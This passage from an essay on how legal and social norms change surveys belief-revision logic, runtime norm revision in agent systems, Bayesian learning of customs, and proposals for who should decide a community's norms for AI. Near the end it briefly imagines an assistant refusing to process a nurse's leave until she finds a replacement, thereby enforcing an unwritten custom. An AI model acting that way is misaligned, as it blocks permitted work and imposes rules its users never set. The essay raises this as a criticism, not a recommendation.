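Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were the first to study changes to a legal code with formal logic, according to Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*. Later, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a general theory of how to change a body of beliefs, *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which logicians call AGM after their initials. It represents a code as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them, and allows three operations:

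- Expansion adds a sentence and whatever follows from it.
- Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it.

For a legal code, contraction corresponds to repeal and revision to amendment. AGM's requirement that revision always accept the new sentence suits law better than belief, because it is reasonable for a statute but not for a rumour.

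The theory has more trouble determining which old rules survive an amendment. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code with two rules: Brasília is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. The legislature then adds a rule that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each old rule alone, but not with both together. The amended code could keep the rule about the capital, keep the rule about the administration, or keep neither. Lawyers can derive these three options logically, but they have to choose between them on other grounds.

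A new statute may also override an old rule without mentioning it. In another of Maranhão and colleagues' examples, a new law lets companies that run federal roads use the roadside commercially, while an older rule lets electricity companies put their lines there. It is unclear whether the road company may charge the electricity company for the space. The newer rule favours the road company. The older one favours the electricity company and is arguably more specific, though lawyers can dispute that. An assistant that learned of the new law could not simply look up which older rules it overrides.

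The wording of the rules matters too, even when two codes have identical consequences. Suppose one hospital bans trainees from working alone at night and defines a trainee as a nurse in her first 12 months. A second hospital has the same two rules, plus a separate rule that bans nurses from working alone at night in their first 12 months. Both hospitals then shorten the trainee period to six months. A nurse in her eighth month may now work alone at night in the first hospital but not in the second. A program that stored only the consequences would have treated the two hospitals identically and been wrong about one of them.

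*Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) gives an odd example in which correcting the evidence in one case changes the legislation. A tax code applies the top rate to people with high incomes, and Nino has a high income, so the set of consequences includes the statement that the top rate applies. If an official removes the statement about Nino's income and a program rebuilds the code from the remaining consequences, the new code applies the top rate whatever anyone earns.

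Deleting the rule itself, rather than a sentence that follows from it, avoids this problem, but the program can then no longer derive anything that depended on the rule, including rights people acquired while it was in force. Most repeals are not meant to take those rights away.

### Abrogation and annulment

Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways of removing a norm. Abrogation normally takes effect from the time of removal (*ex nunc*) and leaves past effects standing, while annulment takes effect from the beginning (*ex tunc*) and removes past effects as well. The terms vary between legal systems, and Maranhão and colleagues note that a court may declare a rule invalid only from the date of its judgment.

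The following example extends one of Governatori and Rotolo's. In 2006 a city has four rules:

1. Anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros counts as needy.
2. A needy person may live in a council flat for free.
3. Anyone in a council flat gets a free bus pass.
4. Anyone over 65 gets a free bus pass.

Marco is 70, earns 4,000 euros and moves into a council flat in 2006. In 2007 the city removes rule 1. It now counts people as needy only if they earn less than 3,000 euros, and gives needy people medical aid.

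| Question in 2007 | If rule 1 is abrogated | If rule 1 is annulled |
|---|---|---|
| Did Marco count as needy in 2006? | Yes | No |
| May he keep the free flat? | Yes, he acquired the right in 2006 | No |
| Does he get a free bus pass? | Yes, through the flat and his age | Yes, through his age alone |
| Does he get medical aid? | No, he earns too much | No |

Under abrogation, some effects of rule 1 have to carry over into 2007 and others must not. Marco keeps the flat, but if his status as needy also carried over, he would qualify for medical aid that the city meant for poorer people. Lawmakers, or a judge interpreting the law, have to specify which effects carry over.

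To represent this, Governatori and Rotolo use two timelines, one that tracks successive versions of the legal system and one that runs inside each version. They write *r*ᵗ@*t*′ for the content of rule *r* at time *t*, according to the version of the law at *t*′. After abrogation, rule 1²⁰⁰⁶@2007 is still the 5,000-euro rule, because the 2007 version of the law does not change the rule for 2006. After annulment, it is empty. Both operations leave rule 1²⁰⁰⁶@2006 unchanged, because nobody can alter what the law was at the time. An earlier idea, to undo every change back to 2006 and then redo them, fails because it produces two competing versions of the 2006 code.

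Emptying rule 1 is still not enough for an annulment, because rule 2 remains valid and its condition was met when Marco moved in. A program that carries conclusions forward would therefore let him keep the flat. In the second part of the study, Governatori and Rotolo have the program list every conclusion that could depend on the annulled one and mark each one as void unless an independent rule supports it. Marco then loses the flat but keeps the bus pass, because rule 4 independently supports it.

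Rotolo later took a milder view of the older methods. According to *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010), revising the explicit rules rather than their consequences can, under some restrictions, capture important aspects of both operations.

The European Court of Justice's interpretations of EU law generally apply from the date the interpreted law took effect, not from the date of the judgment. Its March 2026 ruling on church employment can therefore affect someone a Catholic association dismissed in 2025. An assistant that recorded the ruling as "in force from March 2026" would give that person the wrong answer.

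### Revising rules while a system runs

The designers of a system of software agents may want to change its rules while the agents are running, because they can't foresee every situation. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify such changes by the behaviour they allow. Let Viol(*N*) be all the possible courses of events in which somebody breaks a norm in the set *N*. Replacing *N* with *N*′ is

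- a relaxation if Viol(*N*′) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*)
- a strengthening if Viol(*N*) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*′)
- an alteration in any other case.

In one example, a speed limit of 15 km/h applies on a road 10 km long, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so obeying the norm defeats its purpose. The designer could relax the norm by raising the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the minimum journey time to 30 minutes, by applying it only in heavy traffic, or by ending it halfway along the road. Cutting the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 would also speed up traffic, but by encouraging drivers to break the norm, which would stay as strict as before.

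Before revising a norm, a designer needs to know whether compliance helps the system achieve its goals. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose a supervisor that revises norms when enforcing them seems ineffective. It relies on a Bayesian network, a graph of the probabilities that connect one event with another. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), by the same researchers, uses such a network to learn how obeying or breaking a norm relates to achieving the system's goals. A higher sanction makes sense if the goals are met mostly when agents obey, and a lower one if they are met mostly when agents disobey. In a traffic simulator, two strategies that used the network settled on a revision faster than strategies that didn't, but they needed some knowledge of the agents' preferences, which a designer often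 lacks.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that requirement and work only from records of behaviour. An evaluator labels each record good or bad for the system's goals. A norm then acts as a classifier, which should forbid the bad behaviour and allow the good. In an invented case, the norm forbids driving faster than 70 km/h on a stretch of motorway:

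| Journey | Label | Limit of 70 km/h for everyone | Limit of 60 km/h for lorries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h | Good | Allows | Allows |
| Lorry at 65 km/h | Bad | Allows (error) | Forbids |
| Car at 80 km/h | Good | Forbids (error) | Allows |
| Lorry at 90 km/h | Bad | Forbids | Forbids |

The original norm classifies two of the four journeys correctly, and the revised norm classifies all four correctly. The change is an alteration because the revised norm forbids some behavior that the original allowed and allows some that it forbade.

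Deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Dell'Anna and colleagues instead use a faster approximate method to generate candidate revisions and select those that classify the records best. They tested this method on a simulated motorway with norms on speed and safe distance. The labels combined each vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions and travel time, but neither the vehicles nor the revision program had access to this labelling rule. The revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals.

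Accuracy on old records doesn't guarantee that the new norm will work, because drivers may respond to it in ways the records don't show. Lorries that slow down could cause queues, for instance. The method also takes the goals as given. A hospital could use it to find the notice period that keeps its wards best staffed, but a nurse might object that a rule about religious holidays has purposes besides staffing.

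Members can also revise the rules themselves. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a system in which agents that share a resource can stop at any point and vote on how they share it. They can also vote on the voting rules. Only agents with the power to propose changes can start a vote. The system evaluates each proposal by how far it departs from the existing rules and how it would affect overall performance, and restricts changes that fail these tests. Whoever sets the tests therefore keeps some control over what members can change.

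### Drift and the cost of forgetting

No announcement marks the end of an unwritten norm, so a learner has to decide how long to trust old evidence. Take the Bayesian learner from the two wards, with the same prior of 0.2 and the same compliance rates of 95% with the norm and 50% without it. After 50 compliant acts, the odds that the norm exists are

0.25 × 1.9⁵⁰ ≈ 22 trillion to one.

Each violation divides the odds by ten, so it takes 14 violations in a row to bring the learner's probability for the norm below 50%. If the custom ended and half the nurses still found replacements out of courtesy, the learner would keep recommending the custom for nearly 40 more holidays.

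Forgetting old evidence makes the learner more responsive. If it uses only the last ten acts and all ten were compliant, it gives the norm a probability of 0.99. One violation among the ten lowers this to 0.89, and two lower it to 0.30, so two rule-breakers can make the learner drop a norm that everyone else still follows.

| Acts remembered | Violations needed to drop the norm | Chance that a live norm looks dead | Average delay after the norm ends |
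|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 4 acts |
| Last 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 8 acts |
| All, after 50 compliant acts | 14 in a row | Negligible | Nearly 40 acts |

In the third column, the norm exists and each nurse breaks it 5% of the time, as the learner expects. About one in twelve sets of ten acts will then contain at least two violations. A longer memory makes the learner less likely to mistake these violations for a change in the norm, but slower to detect a real change, and no length avoids both problems.

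A learner can instead keep all its evidence and assume a small chance, say 1% per act, that the norm has just ended. Even after a long run of compliance, it drops the norm if it sees two violations in a row, but not if at least two compliant acts separate them.

Observing sanctions helps the learner more than any adjustment to its memory, because colleagues are more likely to react to a violation if the norm still holds. Suppose, as before, that they go quiet after half of all breaches of a live norm, and one time in ten for unrelated reasons. With two violations among the last ten acts, the probability that the norm still holds is 0.30 if the learner ignores reactions. It rises to 0.93 if colleagues went quiet after both violations and falls to 0.10 if they went quiet after neither. The learner should also check who broke the rule, since two violations by the same nurse may reflect only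 her own view of it.

### What a deployed assistant needs

A record of an enacted change needs more than a single "in force from" date. Tamargo and colleagues list four times to store separately: when a norm becomes part of the legal system, when it is in force, when it can be applied, and when its effects hold. For example, Italy's parliament passed the budget law for 2018 on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018, but one paragraph applied only from 2019 and another had tax effects retroactive to December 2017.

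An assistant must also keep norms that a newer norm has replaced. In another of Tamargo and colleagues' examples, a city requires taxis licensed from 2015 to be yellow, and later requires those licensed from 2018 to be black. The yellow rule still governs a taxi licensed in 2016. A system that overwrote the old rule with the new one would tell the 2016 taxi's driver to repaint it.

Retrieval makes this possible, as in the system for Chinese public-service documents, but the model may still repeat old rules from its training despite the retrieved text. A hospital could test for this by asking about each changed rule twice, once for a date before the change and once for a date after. A model that always gave the newest rule would get the first question wrong, and one that relied on its training would probably get the second wrong.

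The assistant also needs a trigger for someone to review a norm. For law, this could be a new court judgment, a notice in the official gazette or an expiry date in the statute. Some rules change too fast to be reviewed on a fixed schedule. In Kampik and colleagues' vaccination scenario, a new variant can change which patients are eligible, so a booking agent that checked the policy once a month could turn away people who now qualify. For a custom, a useful trigger is a breach that nobody minds, or a nurse's report that the assistant's advice was out of date. Either should lead the assistant to ask the ward about the custom rather than delete it.

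The assistant should record which version of each norm it used in an answer. If the hospital repeals a rule, the assistant's past answers about dates before the repeal remain correct. If a court annuls the rule, those answers may be wrong, and the hospital needs to find the people who relied on them. A nurse who gave up a holiday because of an invalid policy might have a claim. The record can include the version and a way to contact her without storing her whole conversation, which may reveal her religion.

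### When advice changes the norm

An assistant that reports a norm can also keep it alive. Suppose the custom about swaps has ended, and nurses left to themselves would find a replacement half the time. The assistant still recommends the custom, and 80% of nurses follow its advice. Overall compliance is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Observing 90% compliance raises the probability that the Bayesian learner assigns to the custom. With these numbers, the evidence favours the lapsed custom whenever more than about 56% of nurses follow the assistant's advice. A longer memory would not help, because the new evidence is misleading too. The assistant would have to record which nurses had asked for its advice before acting and give their compliance little or no weight.

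The same loop can end a norm that people still follow. If the assistant wrongly tells nurses that nobody expects them to arrange a swap, more of them will stop doing so, and their colleagues may eventually give up objecting. If the whole ward consulted the assistant, its description of the custom, errors included, could become the classification institution that colleagues use to decide what to punish.

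A larger version of this concern is value lock-in, in which AI systems could fix the values of one period in place and make them hard to revise. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what users write. They tested the idea with simulations and data on real GPT use, and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after new versions were released. These drops are consistent with lock-in but don't establish it, because a new version can also attract different users or tasks. Less diverse conversations also don't necessarily mean that a community's norms have stopped changing.

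AI agents may also develop conventions among themselves. On the social network Moltbook, only AI agents can post, comment and vote, while people can watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts by 148,000 agents from Moltbook's first month, in January and February 2026. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear convention. At least one group did in 130 of the communities (69%).

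Similar posts alone don't show a norm, though, because agents built on the same models may write alike without expecting anything of one another. Agents' reactions to a flood of posts about a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 are better evidence. On 9 February, 96% of posts were machine-readable trading messages. Some appeared in communities with no connection to trading, and agents there objected. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in such communities that discussed the flood, and 305 of them were complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the flood but received none of it, which resembles punishment by third parties. They did not measure whether the complaints reduced the trading posts.

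A learner that infers norms by counting behaviour could get them badly wrong. On 9 February, a program using the 90% adoption threshold common in research on software agents would have identified posting trading messages as Moltbook's norm, while agents there were complaining about those messages.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their later posts had less in common with the interests in their profiles. The increase is weak evidence that upvotes led agents to post more, because an agent whose most popular post came early would have most of its posts after it anyway. The profiles had little influence from the start. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between agents' profiles and what they wrote fell from 0.51 on the first day to 0.48 over the first week. Randomly paired profiles and texts typically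 scored 0.49.

If upvotes do change what agents write, an assistant that learns a forum's customs from popular replies is exposed to another feedback loop. Some of those replies may come from agents that adapted to earlier votes, and some of the votes may come from agents too. To learn what the forum's human members expect, the assistant would need to know which posts, votes and complaints came from people.

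## Who decides what a community's norms are

Even if an assistant knew which posts and votes on a forum came from people, it would have to decide whose view counts when those people disagree. The founders, the moderators and the newest members might each describe the forum's customs differently. People in the nurse's ward and her church could disagree in the same way. Several recent proposals would take this decision away from the company that trained the model, but they differ on who should make it instead.

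### The appropriateness framework

Some approaches to AI alignment assume that moral disagreement comes from error. On this view, rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would settle on one ethics, which an AI system could pursue. In 2004, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that those wishes would agree.

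Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and reject it. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They also point out that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to design an assistant around an agreement that nobody has reached, although it doesn't refute the axiom, because no real debate takes place under ideal conditions.

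*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats a society as a group of people who disagree about basic values but live together by means of norms, courts and legislatures. Its appropriateness framework judges an AI system by whether its behaviour suits the setting. For example, a comedy-writing app may produce swear words that a kindergarten teaching app should not. A single standard for both would make the comedy app bland.

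The framework has four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system receives information about its setting, such as the region, people's roles and local holidays.
- Community customisation: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters and have defined responsibilities.

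Under this scheme, the developer of a general model would keep basic safety guardrails in place, and others would adapt the model to particular communities.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that contextual grounding requires personal data, and they suggest safeguards such as processing it on the user's own device. Li and colleagues found in NormGym that current models mostly lack an ability that continual adaptation requires.

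*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People enforce implicit norms consistently but struggle to put them into words, so any written statement of a community's norms will leave some out. The paper also treats standards of good reasoning as norms that vary between groups. One group may trust experiments, while another trusts its elders or a sacred text. A committee that settles disputes by debate therefore favours members who argue in the way it prefers.

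### Polycentric governance in Ostrom's work

The idea of polycentric governance owes much to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the farmers around Valencia in Spain, who have run their own canals for centuries with no single office in charge of the whole system. The farmers on each canal elect an official to enforce its rules, and these officials meet weekly as a court to settle disputes over water.

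A system is polycentric if it has several centres of decision-making that are formally independent but take one another into account. Such a system can leave some decisions to larger units. When Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities and suburbs in the 1970s, they found that the right size depended on the task. Small departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling neighbourhoods, while larger organisations were better placed to run crime laboratories and training.

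For the nurse's assistant, a polycentric arrangement might let the ward describe its custom about swaps, the hospital write the roster policy, and the state set the law on leave. The developer would keep only the guardrails against severe harm.

Ostrom's evidence supports some parts of this arrangement better than others. The communities that managed their resources well usually had clear boundaries, and their members could see whether others kept the rules and could help change those rules. A ward or a small forum resembles these communities, but a religion with believers in 40 countries doesn't, and neither do the users of a public chatbot, most of whom will never meet.

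### Model Specification Institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose a new kind of body, a Model Specification Institution (MSI), to classify conduct for AI agents. People who are unsure what their community allows can follow the news, consult a lawyer or ask a colleague. An agent that makes thousands of decisions needs a source it can consult as quickly as it makes them, which an MSI would provide.

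A citizens' assembly, an expert panel, a digital jury or an oversight board could sit on an MSI. Democratic procedures would determine how to select the members, much as the law determines how courts select jurors, and AI developers would not pick them. The MSI would publish its decisions in several forms.

| What the MSI publishes | How it reaches an agent |
|---|---|
| A specification document that states the norms | The agent reads it and reasons from it when it faces a choice |
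| Examples of conduct that complies | The developer trains the agent on them |
| A reward model that scores conduct by the same norms | The developer uses the scores in training |
| A live query service | The agent submits an unclear case and receives a classification |

The query service could send a case to a human jury. It could also return a prediction of what the jury would decide, provided the MSI regularly checked such predictions against real jury decisions.

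The essay illustrates this with an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop one of them. Suppose the retailers' trade association has set up an MSI whose document commits members to stop their agents from giving in to political pressure. The right action for the agent then depends on the official's complaint about the supplier.

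| Official's complaint | Does the document settle it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier opposed the official's re-election | Yes, dropping the supplier would be giving in to political pressure | Ignore the request |
| The supplier used unfair labour practices | No | Ask whether a court or agency has confirmed this, and whether the labour rule is itself in dispute |
| The supplier insulted a wealthy resident | No | Ask the MSI's jury whether this breaches a norm of civility, or whether dropping the supplier would be a favour to the rich |

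Retailers would be free not to join. Some might join for the reputation, and others to avoid supervising every decision their agents make. On matters that a state doesn't leave to private choice, it could require agents to follow the law. It could also run its own MSI for these matters, which could tell an agent whether a court order is valid.

Much depends on who selects an MSI's members. In the trade association's case, the supplier has the most to lose from the decision, but an association of retailers might give suppliers no seat. Several MSIs could also reach different answers. An agent buying goods across a border would need something like choice-of-law rules to determine which state's MSI to consult.

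### What exists so far

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe no MSI in operation, but they point to existing bodies that classify things for many others to act on. For example, certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and shared registries help platforms recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Both kinds of classification are much simpler than deciding whether an insult justifies dropping a supplier.

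*Normative Modules* (2024) uses simulations to test whether an agent new to a community can work out which classification institution the community treats as authoritative. In one experiment, when enough other agents disregarded an institution's classifications, the newcomer learned to disregard the institution too. An agent with this ability could learn whom a community obeys, but not whether that person or body deserves to be obeyed.

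Some developers have asked the public what norms their models should follow. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such exercises. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic and recruited 1,000 demographically representative people to draft principles for a model. The model then showed less social bias than before and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that differed from their views, but it rejected some of their proposals, including one for customised political content. In both exercises, the developer decided what to do with the public's answers.

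Developers can already build an assistant that follows a community's policy, but there is little experience of how a community should agree on that policy. A small model called CoPE applies whatever content policy a community writes, instead of a fixed set of categories. Modular Pluralism connects small models of particular communities to a large general model, and developers can add a new community without retraining the large one. But Laukkonen and colleagues say that few institutional arrangements for AI alignment have been tried at scale.

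### Agreeing on cases instead of principles

A community that agrees on a general principle may still disagree about what it means. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. In Hart's account, judges use discretion in such cases, and each decision guides later ones, so the rule's limits gradually become clear.

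Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, argues that people can accept the same decision for incompatible reasons. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and thinks it helps people with different values to live under one legal system. Caputo proposes a way to find such agreements for AI systems:

1. A participant chooses a statement of principle, such as "treat staff fairly".
2. A language model generates cases to which the principle might apply.
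3. The participant marks the outcomes that match their understanding of it.
4. Researchers look for cases in which people who chose different principles preferred the same outcome.

Suppose the nurse's hospital tried this with its staff. The table shows invented responses to two requests for a day off.

| Request | "Respect conscience" | "Treat all faiths equally" | "Put patients first" |
|---|---|---|---|
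| A nurse asks four weeks ahead and has found a replacement | Allow, because the day is holy to her | Allow, because Christian colleagues get their holidays off | Allow, because the ward has enough staff |
| A nurse asks the night before, and nobody can replace her | Allow | Refuse, as for anyone else | Refuse, because patients would be at risk |

The assistant could treat the first case as settled and apply it to similar requests, even though the three groups would never agree on a principle. It should pass requests like the second to a manager. A vote on principles would have hidden both results. Caputo makes this criticism of Anthropic's public constitution, which adopted principles by majority vote although substantial minorities disagreed.

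Caputo lists several difficulties and says that the proposal still needs empirical testing. The method needs unusual cases, but language models tend to generate typical ones. Some disputes are about principles, and agreement on cases won't resolve them. Someone also has to decide which earlier decisions count as precedents and how much weight each one has. The method has a further gap when applied to a community's norms, since it finds what the participants agree on but doesn't determine who may participate. If only managers took part, the hospital would learn which cases its managers agree on.

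### Dissenters and internal minorities

All these proposals rely on somebody to speak for a community, and that person may not speak for its internal minorities, the members with less power. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar examines this problem in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). A state may let a minority group control its own membership or family law to protect it from the majority, but that power can harm some of the group's own members, often women.

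One of Shachar's examples is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). The Pueblo, a Native American nation in New Mexico, accepted as members the children of men who married outsiders, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, challenged the rule, and the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the Pueblo. An assistant that asked the Pueblo's government about the rule would have received an accurate answer but would not have learned that Martinez objected to it.

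Shachar proposes dividing authority over a subject between the group and the state so that neither has a monopoly. For instance, a religious community might decide who counts as married, while the state decides how a divorced couple divides its property. If one authority failed them, members could turn to the other at defined points, which would give the group's leaders a reason to treat them better.

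An AI system can record who supplied each norm and which members dispute it. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest assemblies of randomly chosen members, which would map disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. They also want dissenting groups to be free to leave and adapt the norms for themselves. Leaving is easy with software but can be very hard in a real community. A woman who leaves her religious community may lose her family, for example, so the right to leave is a poor substitute for a say in the rules.

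### Other objections

Customisation could also entrench oppression. Leibo and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that "appropriate" doesn't mean morally good, and that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. An assistant that learned a ward's customs might direct such tasks to female nurses because everyone seemed to expect it.

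Leibo and colleagues' answer relies on the guardrails and on the other centres of authority, so a ward's custom would still have to comply with discrimination law. This works against a local abuse that the wider society opposes, but less well when every level accepts the abuse, as many societies once accepted slavery. They value stability because it lets people live together, but they also list coercion among its sources. To rule out stable oppression, whoever writes the guardrails needs a moral standard that doesn't depend on local acceptance.

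Customised assistants might also isolate groups from one another. Leibo and colleagues cite a hypothesis that people who identify with many groups find common ground more easily, and most people belong to several. The nurse would use one assistant at work and perhaps another in her congregation. The risk is greater if a single personal assistant applies one community's norms to everything she reads.

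Small communities may be unable to afford any of this. A ward of 20 nurses can't run a jury and a query service, but it could write a one-page policy for a model such as CoPE to apply, or share an institution with other wards, as Valencia's farmers share a court. Laukkonen and colleagues also imagine a market where groups buy ready-made packages of norms, such as a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Buying a package would save money but give the seller much of the power to define the group's norms.

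Deployers might choose whichever community suits them. A hospital that wanted to keep its roster full could consult the religious council that recognises the fewest holy days. Public records of which body a deployer consults would help, because staff and customers could object. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, businesses would also refuse to deal with those that flout shared norms, but that pressure fails if most of them have chosen the same lenient body. A firmer safeguard is to let the nurse name the religious authority she follows, since the norm concerns her conduct and not the hospital's.

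The philosophical objection is that describing a norm doesn't justify it. Leibo and colleagues (2025) reply that their approach is pragmatic, not relativist, because people can rigorously study which mechanisms let diverse groups coexist. This is a reasonable defence of taking norms into account, but not of following every one. An assistant that tells the nurse her colleagues will expect a swap only has to describe the custom accurately. If it refuses to process her leave until she finds a replacement, it is enforcing the custom, and the hospital should justify that to her.

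### Five possible deciders

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The answer depends partly on who decides a community's norms. The table compares five candidates by their legitimacy, how quickly they can change a norm, and how easily people can escape their decisions. The entries are inferences from the cases and proposals above.

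| Decider | Legitimacy | Speed | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, since users didn't elect it, though it can consult them | Fast for instructions, slower for retraining | Users can switch to another model, if its norms differ |
| State | Strong if voters can replace the lawmakers | Usually slow, except by decree | Very hard, since it may require emigration |
| Deployer | Strong for its own policies, weak for customs and religion | Fast, by changing the system prompt | Easier for customers than for employees |
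| Community body | Depends on how members choose it and whether dissenters have a voice | Fast in a small group, slow in a large assembly | Open in principle, but often at a high personal cost |
| Individual user | Strong for her own conduct, absent for other people's rights | Immediate | Easy, since she can change her own settings |

A deployer can rewrite its policy overnight, but employees need time to learn about the change and object to it. A slower procedure can be better because it can give them that time.

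No candidate is best on every measure, but the nurse's question can be divided among several of them, much as Michaels would have courts divide a case. Her religious community should say where its members disagree about the day, and she decides whether to observe it. The ward's nurses are the best source on their own custom, provided the assistant doesn't ask only the senior ones. Any nurse on the ward should be able to see what the assistant has recorded about the custom and challenge an entry, and someone other than the entry's author should decide whether to correct it.
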